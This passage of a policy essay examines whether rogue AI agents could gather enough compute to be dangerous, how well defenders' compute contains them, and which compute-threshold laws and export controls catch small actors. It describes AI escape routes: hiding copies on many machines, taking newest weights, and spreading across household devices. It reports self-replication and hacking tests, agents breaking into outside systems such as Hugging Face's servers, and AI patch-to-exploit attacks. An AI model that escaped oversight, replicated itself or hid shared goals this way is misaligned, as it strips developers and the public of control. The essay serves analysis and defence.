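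Even with these concessions, a rogue AI population could still reach METR's threshold. Five per cent of the compute operating at the end of 2025 was about 800,000 H100e, more than SpaceXAI used and somewhat less than Meta's AI lab did. Renting that much would cost about $2.3 billion a month. A population one-eightieth the size would reach 10,000 H100e.

The critic and Wijk could both be right if large populations of rogue agents are easy to find and small ones are not. If the agents doubled their numbers every month, people would have to remove half of them each month just to stop the growth. People might manage that while the agents were spending millions of dollars, but still fail to find the last few hundred copies.

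How much those last copies matter depends on how capable they are. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* describes a scenario exercise in Washington in which the players shut down a rogue AI by unplugging servers around the world. This took months, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. Most of the players agreed afterwards that it could probably have outmanoeuvred everyone and found a way to expand. The exercise is evidence of what informed people found believable, not of what would happen. But even the critic accepted that a superintelligence could survive and grow like this. A count of chips is a better guide to the danger from AIs of roughly human ability than to the danger from a superintelligence.

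### Outside a developer or still inside one

An AI that leaves a developer gives up most of what would make it powerful.

| What it needs | Still inside a large developer | On its own |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 0.6% of OpenAI's end-2025 fleet would be 10,000 H100e | It has to pay for chips or take them over |
| The next model | It may work on the next model, or even influence its training | It keeps the weights it has unless it downloads or steals better ones |
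| Money | The developer pays the bills | It needs about $29 million a month to rent 10,000 H100s |
| People | Staff maintain the machines and may trust its work | It has to hire strangers or deceive them |
| Shutdown | One company can stop every copy, if it notices | Nobody controls all the machines |

The outside AI is better off only in the last row, which explains why an AI might leave a company. If it stayed hidden inside, like the rogue deployments that METR considered feasible in early 2026, a single discovery could shut it down completely. If copies were running on many owners' machines, the rest would survive the discovery of any one of them.

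Tests of whether a model can replicate itself can't establish that it is safe inside a company. Wijk argued that an AI too unskilled to avoid shutdown would pose little threat. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that such an AI might still do serious harm through the access its developer gives it, because companies may give AIs wide powers internally with few controls. Wijk agreed and limited the claim to AIs operating independently.

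An AI could also combine the two routes by preparing its escape inside a developer and taking the newest weights with it. It would then start with a model that nobody outside had, but if Mythos is as large as rumoured, each copy of a model that size would need more than 60 H100s, so 10,000 H100s would hold only about 160 copies. Each copy can run several agents at once, but 60 well-connected chips are much harder to find than one.

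### What the tests have found

Until 2025, most evaluations tested the separate skills that replication requires. RepliBench, AISI's set of tests, covers getting resources, copying model weights, running them on new machines and keeping them running there. A model that fails these tests probably can't replicate by itself, but AISI warns that passing all of them wouldn't prove that it can. In the third quarter of 2025, AISI found that the best models were improving at several of these skills, though only in simplified, controlled settings.

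Researchers at Fudan University tested the whole sequence at once. Their paper, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), reported that existing systems could complete it and concluded that AI had passed a "red line". That September, *SOCK* (2025) gave eight frontier models replication tasks in a controlled environment, and they completed 26 of 40. The differences between models came mostly from how efficiently they worked. Neither study tested whether an AI could earn enough to cover its costs or survive attempts to remove it.

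Later tests required the AI to break into the machine first. In Palisade Research's *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 broke into another computer and set up a working copy of an AI there in 81% of attempts, and GPT-5.4 did so in 33%. A year earlier, Claude Opus 4 had succeeded in about 5%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*. In August, the newsletter Import AI (2026) described a separate study with a success rate of about 37% for the whole sequence, in which the AI had some ready-made tools to help with the copying.

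The 81% overstates how well Opus could spread. Claude and GPT can't access their own weights, so they installed Qwen, a family of open models from Alibaba, instead. The next attack would depend on Qwen's skill. One Qwen model with 27 billion weights copied itself in 33% of attempts while running on a single A100, the predecessor to Nvidia's H100. At that rate, each copy would have to attack more than three equally easy targets for the population to grow.

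Real targets would usually be harder to hack than the test systems, where the researchers had deliberately planted weaknesses. In Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, the security expert Jamieson O'Reilly compared such test environments to "soft jelly" and said that sending 100 gigabytes of weights across a company's network would attract attention. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, another expert said that a model as powerful as Mythos could not currently replicate because it needs too many resources.

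The tests also measured only whether models could replicate when told to, not whether they would choose to. A person could tell an AI to replicate, or an AI might seek more compute to finish a task. Wiblin suggests that the need to finish a task could lead to rogue deployments inside companies, because training rewards models for pursuing a solution by whatever means they can find.

### Could it live on household devices?

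In October 2026 Anthropic tested whether AI could spread without data centres. It chose cheap internet-connected devices, such as television boxes, because they are often poorly secured. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*, the open model GLM-5.2 spread a much smaller Llama model to all eight machines on a simplified test network in four of five trials, and to seven in the other. GLM-5.2 itself ran on a separate server because the test machines could not hold it.

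Models small enough to run on cheap devices could do many of the steps of self-replication but could not reliably complete them all. One with 9 billion weights got an AI running on eight of nine types of hardware. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports Anthropic's projection that, if small models kept improving at their past rate, they could replicate on their own by the end of 2026, which is weeks away. Even if the projection is right about their skill, they would have very little compute to work with.

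Anthropic linked 15 television boxes, which cost about $55 each, and ran a model with 26 billion weights on them. Together they produced 0.39 tokens a second, so a 1,000-token answer would take 43 minutes. GPT-6.2 Astra typically used 73 million tokens to break into AISI's simulated company network, and the 15 boxes would need almost six years to generate that many.

A larger network of devices would help, but not enough. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* mentions Kimwolf, a network of more than 1.8 million hijacked Android devices discovered in 2025. If all of them ran at the speed of Anthropic's boxes, they would produce about as many tokens a day as 100 H100e running GPT-5, but from a much weaker model. It would take around 180 million boxes to match 10,000 H100e. Better software could reduce that number, as could using gaming computers,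 which are far more powerful. Still, an AI confined to cheap devices would fall far short of METR's mark.

Such a network could nevertheless last a long time. Anthropic describes one possible form as a slow "digital slime mold" and expects that some future agents will not be under human control. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that the network could take days to complete parts of the replication process and still grow if each device infected enough others.

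Some agents could spread without carrying a model. *Personality self-replicators* describes agents like those built with OpenClaw, an open-source program, which consist mainly of a few small text files and rely on a model that somebody else runs. Copying the files takes almost no compute. At the average price that American businesses paid for tokens in September, an agent that used as many tokens as GPT-5 would cost between 7 and 68 cents to do work that takes a person an hour. The essay compares such agents to computer viruses and doesn't consider them a likely threat to humanity's existence. As long as they depend on a commercial model, its provider can cut them off.

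### What has happened outside the laboratory

The break-ins of summer 2026 did not amount to rogue replication. OpenAI's agents ran code on Hugging Face's servers, but OpenAI could still stop them by shutting down its own machines. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes Anthropic's incidents to a misunderstanding with a testing partner that left the test environment connected to the internet. Those models got into outside systems but did not set up independent copies of themselves. Financial Express' *Anthropic warns small AI models may soon self-replicate on smart home devices* reports that Anthropic said in October that no fully autonomous rogue replicator existed.

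A rogue AI would almost certainly need chips in data centres to reach 10,000 H100e. Anthropic's experiments did not demonstrate replication in data centres, though its researchers consider it possible that a model with strong hacking skills could do it quickly. GPT-6.2 Astra's success against AISI's network makes that more plausible than it was in 2024, but an AI built on the best open models would currently be a much weaker hacker.

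## Would defenders with more compute contain a small actor's AI?

A small group's AI would not be acting in an empty world. The large developers would have better models and far more chips, and could use them to protect everyone else. People who worry mainly about large developers often rely on this argument, which has four steps:

1. The developers with the most compute reach a dangerous capability first.
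2. They have some months before small groups can download a model that matches theirs.
3. They use those months to find weaknesses and help people fix them.
4. When small groups catch up, the large developers still run far more agents, and can use well-behaved models against badly behaved ones.

In a reply to Andrew Dickson's essay on open models, a researcher who studies how to reduce the risk from misaligned AI said they thought the world would be better off if some developers, preferably the most powerful, had their AI under control, even if others ran misaligned AI without safeguards. The researcher's reason was that the controlled AI could defend against the misaligned AI and compete with it for resources and in research.

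The argument holds only if the large developers control their own AI, defence takes no more resources than attack, and people act on the warnings they get.

### Does a small share of resources mean a small share of influence?

*The strategy-stealing assumption*, by Paul Christiano (paulfchristiano, 2019), makes the idea more exact. Suppose misaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and people control 99%. Whatever the AI does to gain influence over the long-term future, a group of people with equal resources could do something similar. If the AI makes a clever investment, for example, they can make the same one and keep the profits. If people formed 99 such groups, each as effective as the AI, each group should end up with as much influence as the AI, giving people 99% of the total. They could do even better by joining forces to shut the AI down.

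By this reasoning, a group with the equivalent of 1,000 H100 chips would matter very little, since it would have only 0.006% of the AI compute operating at the end of 2025.

Christiano considers the assumption a useful approximation and lists eleven ways it could fail. The most important is that people may not know how to build aligned AI, in which case they can't copy a strategy that depends on having a very capable AI. Some of the other failures favour a small, reckless opponent. An AI could threaten to release an engineered plague, and people would have no equivalent threat to make against it. It could also devote all its resources to gaining influence. If people devoted only a tenth of theirs, an AI with 1% of the world's resources would get about 9% of the influence.

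The argument also draws on games in which the players' shares always add up to the same total. A critic gave a counterexample in which everyone can lose. Two equally strong players, A and B, take turns with a button that gives whoever presses it a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of ruining both. Each can press it, pass or surrender, and if both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning. Winning is worth 3 to either player. A values B's victory at 2, but B values A's victory at 0, the same as ruin.

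If A passes, B will press, because 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 is better than 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. A's choices are therefore worth:

| A's choice | Value to A |
|---|---|
| Surrender | 2 |
| Press | 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 |
| Pass | 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 |

A is as strong as B but surrenders because A cares about avoiding ruin and B doesn't. But this result depends on A finding B's victory fairly tolerable. If A valued it at less than 1.8, A would press the button. People who expected a rogue AI to kill them would have no reason to surrender, though they might have to take a terrible risk to stop it.

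The strategy-stealing argument also concerns influence over the long-term future. An AI that ended up with 1% of that influence could still kill a great many people along the way.

### Can defenders trust their own AI?

An AI that protects a company's network needs to read the company's code, watch its traffic and perhaps shut down its machines. The same access would be useful to a misaligned AI. If a large developer's agents were secretly working together against the developer, having more of them would weaken the defence.

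OpenAI has made progress on a milder version of this problem since its agents attacked Hugging Face. Clubic's *OpenAI lance GPT-6 Cyber pour traquer les failles et tester leur exploitation* describes a test of GPT-6 Cyber, a hacking model that OpenAI offers only to selected security specialists. The model had to attack one service and leave alone several others that were easier to break into. It respected this limit in 99.93% of runs without any safety instruction, compared with 94.49% for GPT-5.6 Cyber, and in every run when given one. OpenAI also abandoned GPT-6.1 Astra, which was more capable than its predecessor but respected limits less.

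At a rate of 0.07%, a million runs without the instruction would still include about 700 violations, and OpenAI refused to explain what the model did in those cases. Defenders can tolerate occasional violations if other agents or people catch them, but not a hidden goal shared by every copy, which this kind of test might not reveal.

### Can attackers learn from the fixes?

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, provides some of the best evidence that large developers can help defenders. With early access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, it fixed 271 flaws in a single release. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* concludes that "defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively". The model was especially useful for finding ways to escape the sandbox that isolates a web page from the rest of the computer. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*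 (2026) explains that such flaws are very hard to find with fuzzing, an older method that feeds a program large amounts of unusual input.

GPT-6 Cyber later found 81 previously unknown critical flaws in Firefox, even though Mozilla had already searched the code with several generations of leading models. OpenAI's researchers reported the flaws with suggested fixes. This supports the larger-defender argument, but it also shows that one round of searching doesn't make software safe from the next model.

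Fixing a flaw can also help attackers. In open-source software, the corrected code is often public before users receive the update. During this interval, known as the patch gap, an attacker can compare the old and new code, identify the flaw and use it against people still running the old version.

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that Epoch AI researchers tested whether an open model could do this by itself. They gave GLM-5.3 only the information that was available when each version of Firefox came out. It built a working attack on all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Anyone who opened the attacker's web page would have had a file stolen from their computer without clicking on anything.

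Each attack cost about $1,000 in compute, enough to rent five H100s for two days. The model had up to 48 hours, and its fastest attempt took 12. The researchers had spent more than $100,000 on preparations and earlier experiments, so a beginner could not have done all of this for $1,000, but another attacker could reuse the method once somebody had developed it. No provider's safeguards stopped the researchers, even though the only sign that they weren't criminals was their own description of the work as a security exercise.

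The published fixes weren't enough by themselves to produce a working attack. In one attempt, GLM-5.3 used a fix to gain control of the browser's memory, found that other protections still blocked it, and added further stages until the attack worked. All the attacks on the most recent versions needed a second, unpublished flaw. The researchers reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October, so similar attacks should now be harder.

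Google's Chrome browser held up against similar attacks, although the researchers spent about $100,000 on compute trying to break it. However, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that in a test by Anthropic, a smaller version of GLM-5.3 combined two publicly known Chrome flaws into a working attack. This took 20 minutes of a person's attention and eight hours of computing, at a cost of $20.40. Chrome users who update late may be much less safe than the first result suggests.

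Ament and colleagues' results show that a defender can't simply use its extra compute to produce more fixes, because each fix may give attackers a clue. They make no claim about whether AI helps attackers or defenders more overall. Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week, but GLM-5.3 needed less than two days. Thomas reports in *Firefox : pourquoi Mozilla veut éviter de publier certains correctifs en même temps* that Mozilla also plans to publish fixes for different layers of protection at different times, so that an attacker who learns about one flaw gets less help in finding the next. Mozilla already keeps some tests that could reveal a flaw private until users have the fix.

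### Finding flaws is faster than fixing them

Much of the world's software depends on small teams, often volunteers, who can't respond as quickly as Mozilla. Anthropic has used its models to search hundreds of open-source projects for flaws and publishes a running count. The June figures below come from the Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits*, and the November figures come from Anthropic (2026).

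| | June 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to the software's maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws that maintainers had fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Share fixed | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not fixed | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Maintainers fixed a larger share in November, but the backlog had tripled. At the pace of those months, they would need more than three years to clear it, even if Anthropic reported nothing new.

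The number of fixes may be lower still. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), the security company VulnCheck counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, with another 4,866 reported to maintainers. VulnCheck had found a similar mismatch in September, when Anthropic's headline figure was 421 and the ledger listed 202. Whichever count is right, maintainers had fixed only a small fraction of the flaws Anthropic had reported. A fix also protects only the people who install it, and neither count measures how many do.

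Some of the backlog isn't dangerous. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its reports straight to maintainers without an independent check, partly because some maintainers had asked for everything. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used download tool cURL, examined 34 of the 45 reports he had received. He found that 19 did not describe security flaws and confirmed six low-severity flaws. So there are fewer serious unfixed flaws than the table suggests, but maintainers have to spend time working out which reports describe them.

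Anthropic says the bottleneck is people's capacity to check, report and fix flaws. By November its models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws, and the outside security companies it hired had reviewed 6,376 of them. More compute would let the models flag more possible flaws, but it wouldn't give people more time to check them.

AI could take over more of the checking and repair. OpenAI used GPT-6 Cyber to report 304 critical flaws in Linux, the operating system on many of the world's servers, and supplied a proposed fix with each. Anthropic and other developers could do the same for smaller projects. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) describes how organisations might use AI agents to find and fix flaws in the software they run, without waiting for the company that made it to release a fix. Defenders could then turn compute into protection much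 faster. But they would have to let an AI change working systems, and a bad fix, like an attack, can shut down a hospital's computers.

### Can the victims use the best models?

The large developers' compute protects other people only if those people can use it. When Hugging Face investigated the July break-in, it first tried leading models through commercial services. It had to send them real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept the attackers' data and any stolen passwords in-house.

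In this case, the defender was a company with far less compute than OpenAI, and it used an open model to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues that all defenders need powerful models without restrictions. Saxe complains in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that defenders could not use Anthropic's best model while attackers could freely download one nearly as good.

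Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks Delangue overstates the benefit. According to The Next Web, he argues that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't, so giving both the same model would help the gang more.

Hugging Face might not have needed an open model if it had already had permission to use a closed one. OpenAI added the company to its trusted access programme afterwards, according to CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Baird, recommends extending such controlled access instead of removing safeguards. That seems better for organisations that can prove who they are, but they need access before an attack. Hugging Face is well known in the industry and has its own engineers and servers, whereas a small hospital would probably have neither trusted access nor anyone to run an open model.

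Even a clear public warning may not be enough to protect software makers. In June Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview could turn recent security fixes into attacks within hours, for roughly $2,000 each. It also reported that the model had produced eight working attacks from 18 Firefox fixes without human help. About four months later, an open model could attack every new version of Firefox. Anthropic had seen the danger first and warned everyone, as it should under the larger-defender argument, but one of the best-prepared software makers was still exposed.

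### Biological weapons are the hard case

A defender who stops 99% of attacks does well against hackers. If criminals made 10,000 attempts, 100 would succeed, and most of the victims would eventually recover. But if 100 groups tried to release a dangerous virus and defenders stopped 99 of them, the remaining one might start a pandemic.

Compute does little to speed up the slowest parts of the response. Moderna settled on the design of its covid vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020. British and American regulators did not authorise the first vaccines until that December, because companies had to test them on tens of thousands of people and build up production. A better AI might shorten some of this work, but trials would still have to wait for people's bodies to respond, and factories would have to make the doses.

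Defenders can do more before a pathogen is released than after. Companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences, and AI could help them recognise disguised ones. Developers can also watch for customers who ask their models about weapons. A group that runs an open model on its own server avoids that monitoring, though it may still have to order materials from a supplier.

The difficulty of laboratory work probably provides more protection at present than the defenders' compute does. That protection would weaken if AI became much better at guiding beginners through the work, and a developer with a thousand times more compute could not restore it.

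### When does a compute advantage protect?

| Threat | How much the defenders' extra compute helps | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| A rogue AI tries to overtake the large developers through research | A great deal, because research speed depends on compute | Theft of the developers' best model, or hidden misalignment in their own AI |
| A rogue AI gathers a large fleet of chips | A great deal, because defenders can search for it and chip owners can cut it off | Small groups of copies on machines that nobody checks |
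| Attacks on well-maintained software | Quite a lot, because defenders can find many flaws first | Delay between publishing a fix and installing it |
| Attacks on neglected software | Little, unless AI can also make and install the fixes | Too few people to check and repair it |
| Release of a dangerous virus | Little after the release, somewhat more before it | One success |

More compute helps a defender most when both sides are doing the same kind of work, as in AI research. It helps much less when the attacker needs to succeed only once and the defender has to protect millions of people or machines. A large defender could therefore probably stop a rogue AI from becoming the world's most capable AI, but might not stop it from doing serious harm first.

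### Is the world vulnerable by default?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the general problem in his 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He compared inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been beneficial or mixed, but a black ball would be a technology that destroys civilisation by default, and we might draw one. In his best-known example, anyone could make a nuclear bomb from ordinary materials. Among billions of people, someone would want to use one, and no police force could stop everyone who tried.

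Bostrom argued that a world like ours would probably not survive such a discovery. States can't reliably prevent small groups from acting in secret, the world has no effective government above them, and people's motives vary too widely to count on everyone's restraint. Survival would require far stronger policing and international cooperation. He imagined an extreme form of policing in which everyone wears a device that constantly records what they do. An open model that let almost anyone make a pandemic virus would be a black ball, and the number of chips its opponents had would make little difference.

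A commenter on Dickson's essay suggested a less drastic approach of assuming that bad actors will get dangerous models and spending far more on defence than anyone spends on attack. How dangerous an invention is depends partly on how well people have prepared for it. A biological weapon, for example, would do much less damage if buildings already had air filtration good enough to stop most viruses and factories could make vaccines within weeks. This approach would also avoid giving governments a total surveillance system, which would be very useful to anyone planning a coup.

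Bostrom also favours developing protective technologies early, but he doubts they would be enough against every black ball. For biological weapons, the disagreement is largely about time. Open models trail the best closed ones by about six months. Mozilla was able to fix hundreds of browser flaws within that time, but refitting a country's schools and hospitals with better ventilation would take longer, so governments would have to start long before any AI developer raised an alarm.

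## Which actors do compute limits in law and treaty proposals catch?

Governments try to limit who has dangerous AI models by regulating developers whose training runs exceed a set amount of compute and by restricting who may buy or rent AI chips. Most of these rules apply to large companies, and almost none of those in force in December 2026 apply to a small group that runs an open model on a few rented servers.

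### Why lawmakers chose training compute

A law can define dangerous AI models by the compute used to train them. A developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will use because it has to arrange the chips in advance, and an inspector could check the figure against power bills and cloud invoices. Capability is the more obvious measure, but nobody can test a model before it exists, and experts disagree about what the tests mean.

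As Ord's Forethought essay explains, a high threshold also lets lawmakers single out the few potentially dangerous models and leave the great majority alone. A company that can pay for a very large training run can usually also afford some safety testing.

The compute limits in current laws and proposals differ by a factor of up to 10,000. The table shows how long it would take and how much it would cost to reach each limit with 1,000 H100s running at 40% of their peak speed, at November's median on-demand price of $3.92 per GPU per hour.

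| Training compute | Time on 1,000 H100s | Rental cost | Where the line appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | 7 hours | $27,000 | Draft halt agreement (monitoring) |
| 10^23 FLOP | 3 days | $270,000 | Draft halt agreement (ban on further training of existing models) |
| 10^24 FLOP | 4 weeks | $2.7 million | Draft halt agreement (ban on all training) |
| 10^25 FLOP | 9.5 months | $27 million | EU AI Act |
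| 10^26 FLOP | 8 years | $270 million | California, New York and the main bill in Congress |

### Laws for the largest developers

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the Act's timetable let the European Commission start fining developers a year later. The Commission can also extend the duties to a model below the threshold if it judges that the model's impact is as great. Developers of open-weight models above the threshold must comply too.

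The Act does not apply to AI used only for military or national security purposes, so it would not cover a secret state project. Its duties apply to models that developers put on the European market. It is less clear how far they cover models used only inside a company, which is where a rogue deployment would start.

California and New York set a compute threshold ten times higher. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually called SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. The law defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. Most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, which must publish safety frameworks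 and follow them.

New York's RAISE Act uses the same two figures and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Anthropic pays SpaceX $3 million about every two hours for rented chips, so bad publicity may matter more to it than the fine. An Illinois law that takes effect the same day also requires independent audits.

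The state laws do cover companies' internal use of AI. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) explains that large developers must send New York summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, currently every quarter. California has a similar duty. Officials could therefore learn about a dangerous model while only the company's staff are using it, provided the company has recognised the danger.

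Both states count a single incident as a catastrophe only if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). A model that evades its developer's control can count, but lawful federal government activity does not. California also requires developers to report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI would have had to report it there only if it qualified on other grounds.

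Congress has not passed a comparable law. The main proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which two members of the US House of Representatives introduced in July. It also uses the 10^26 threshold, but sorts developers by their finances over the previous three years. Those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending would have to publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year. For developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, a licensed inspection body would also assess whether their precautions were adequate. Any loss of control of a frontier model would count as a critical safety incident, even if it hurt no one.

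The bill would let officials raise the compute threshold but never lower it. Raising it would spare small developers as large training runs become cheaper. But dangerous capabilities will also take less compute over time, so models that have them could fall below the threshold.

The bill's co-author Jay Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a full House vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that at the start of December the other co-author, Lori Trahan, was still rewriting the bill and might go ahead without him. For three years, the original package would have overridden state laws on how developers build models. Trahan's version would override only the weaker ones and would add audits of AI systems that help to build their successors. If Congress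 doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

### The White House's voluntary review

President Trump set up a lighter procedure by executive order in June. A developer may give federal agencies access to a new model for up to 30 days before release so they can look for cybersecurity risks. TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* (2026) notes that the order rules out using the procedure for compulsory licensing. The order left the agencies to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".

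Outsiders can't say where the agencies drew that line, because the White House finalised the framework in August but had still not published it on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Three people familiar with the policy said unofficially that it exempts open-weight models, according to The Standard's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* and Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett's *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (2026). The likely reason is competition with China.

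If those accounts are right, the review covers a few large companies that agree to take part and leaves out the models that a small group could download. Exempting open models is easier to defend while they are worse at hacking than closed ones, but it will become much harder if they match GPT-6.2 Astra's hacking ability in 2027, as AISI expects they may.

### How a model can stay under the line

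Ord's main objection to training thresholds is that they ignore the compute people use when they run a model. Suppose that a developer trains a model with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the European threshold, and a user then lets it spend 10,000 times more inference than usual on each task. Each order of magnitude of inference is worth about 0.7 orders of magnitude of pre-training, so the model performs as if its training had taken

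10^(24 + 0.7 × 4) = 10^26.8 ≈ 6 × 10^26 FLOP

Ord rounds this to 10^27. By this rule, the model would perform better than one trained with exactly 10^26 FLOP, but it would not count as a frontier model under any current law.

Matching a model at either legal threshold would take much less than 10,000 times more inference. By the same rule, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would need about 27 times more inference to match one at the European threshold, and about 720 times more to match one at the American threshold. On a task that usually takes a million tokens, 720 times more is 720 million tokens. One H100 could generate that many in about 18 days at the rate Epoch AI estimated for GPT-5, and renting it for that long would cost about $1,700. The 10^24 FLOP model would probably be cheaper to run than GPT-5.

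The rule can't hold for every model and task, because extra inference stops helping at some point. Ord doubted that a model of GPT-4's generation could make good use of 100,000 times more inference compute. But OpenAI had shown o3 using 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model, and Ord thought that a research tool based on o3 might already outperform a model trained with 10^26 FLOP.

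Lawmakers could count inference towards the threshold, but they would then be regulating how people use a model, and the same model could be legal for one customer and not for another. Ord suggests a second, lower threshold, perhaps 10^24 FLOP, for models trained to benefit from long reasoning. That distinction would have been useful in early 2025, but nearly every leading model now reasons at length, so in practice the proposal would lower the threshold a hundredfold.

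Even without extra inference, the thresholds miss some very good open models. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 nearly matched GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index, but Epoch estimates that its training took only a little over half the compute set by the European threshold. GPT-5 may also have been below the American threshold, though OpenAI still has to register in New York. Kimi K3 has nearly three times as many weights as K2.5. If its training compute grew in proportion, it took about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the European threshold but far below the American one.

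The revenue tests exclude other developers. Z.ai's 2025 revenue was far below $500 million, so it would not have counted as a large frontier developer under California or New York law even if it had trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. A fast-growing company can have a valuable model well before it has $500 million in sales.

The exact compute threshold hardly matters for small groups, though, because these laws regulate whoever trained the model. A group that downloads an open model and removes its safeguards uses far less than 10^26 FLOP. Under the European Commission's guidelines, whoever modifies a model normally takes on the developer's duties only if the changes used more than a third of the original training compute. Teaching Llama 3.1 405B to reason would have taken less than a millionth of its training compute. If the group used its modified model to attack a hospital, it would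 break criminal law, but no AI regulator would have had a reason to look at it beforehand.

### Export controls and smuggling

Chips are easier to control than models because a company has to manufacture and ship each one. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, though the policy has changed several times. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) loosened it by requiring officials to consider each licence application for certain chips on its merits, instead of starting from a presumption of refusal.

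Lau and colleagues report that by 11 May the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since stopped sending its H200 chips to China. If all 880,000 were as fast as an H100, they would have increased China's compute by about half. One licensing decision can therefore affect China's compute more than many years of ordinary smuggling prosecutions.

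The prosecuted cases are small by comparison. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that Hao Global, a Texas company, and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. At about $30,000 each, that is roughly 5,000 chips, less than 2% of Epoch AI's lowest estimate of the number smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025.

Enforcement can also be slow. Commerce Department agents spent months investigating the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed for suspected smuggling before the case passed to the Justice Department in late 2025, according to a New York Times investigation that Lau and colleagues describe. The Commerce Department did not put Megaspeed on its Entity List, which restricts access to American technology, until 23 November 2026, when it also listed six other companies from Southeast Asia.

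Export controls target a rival state and its companies. They probably make Chinese developers less likely to lose control of a very large fleet of AI systems, because those developers have fewer chips. But the controls don't stop Chinese developers from publishing models, which a small group in Europe or the United States can run on legally rented chips.

### Checks on people who rent chips

Chinese companies could get around the ban on buying chips by renting them in other countries. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 tries to prevent this. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if it knows the data centre will rent more than a set amount of compute to companies based in China or certain other countries. The rule can also apply to chips already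 installed, and existing data centres have 90 days to get a licence for such customers.

The rule makes the supplier responsible for finding out whom the data centre serves. The supplier must keep records of how the data centre checks its customers, including who owns them. If the data centre won't answer, the supplier must resolve the matter before shipping anything. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), suppliers also need licences to send chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and in many cases to the United Arab Emirates. US-headquartered companies are mostly exempt in the first five countries.

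The limit works out at about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Renting that many chips costs about $2.1 million a month, and they would run about 11,000 agents at 15 per chip. A Chinese developer that needs hundreds of thousands of chips would have trouble staying below the limit, but a criminal group wouldn't. The group could also rent from several unconnected data centres, which would be awkward for training a model but would work well for running agents.

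The checks also establish only whether a customer belongs to a company from a restricted country, not whether it plans to run an agent without precautions. An American gang would pass, and an AI that had escaped its operator might too, if it used a shell company in Delaware and could find a person to sign the papers. To catch either, sellers would have to verify who is behind much smaller orders and watch for signs of misuse. That would be a lot of work, because legitimate customers rent many eight-chip servers.

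### Can a chip report where it is?

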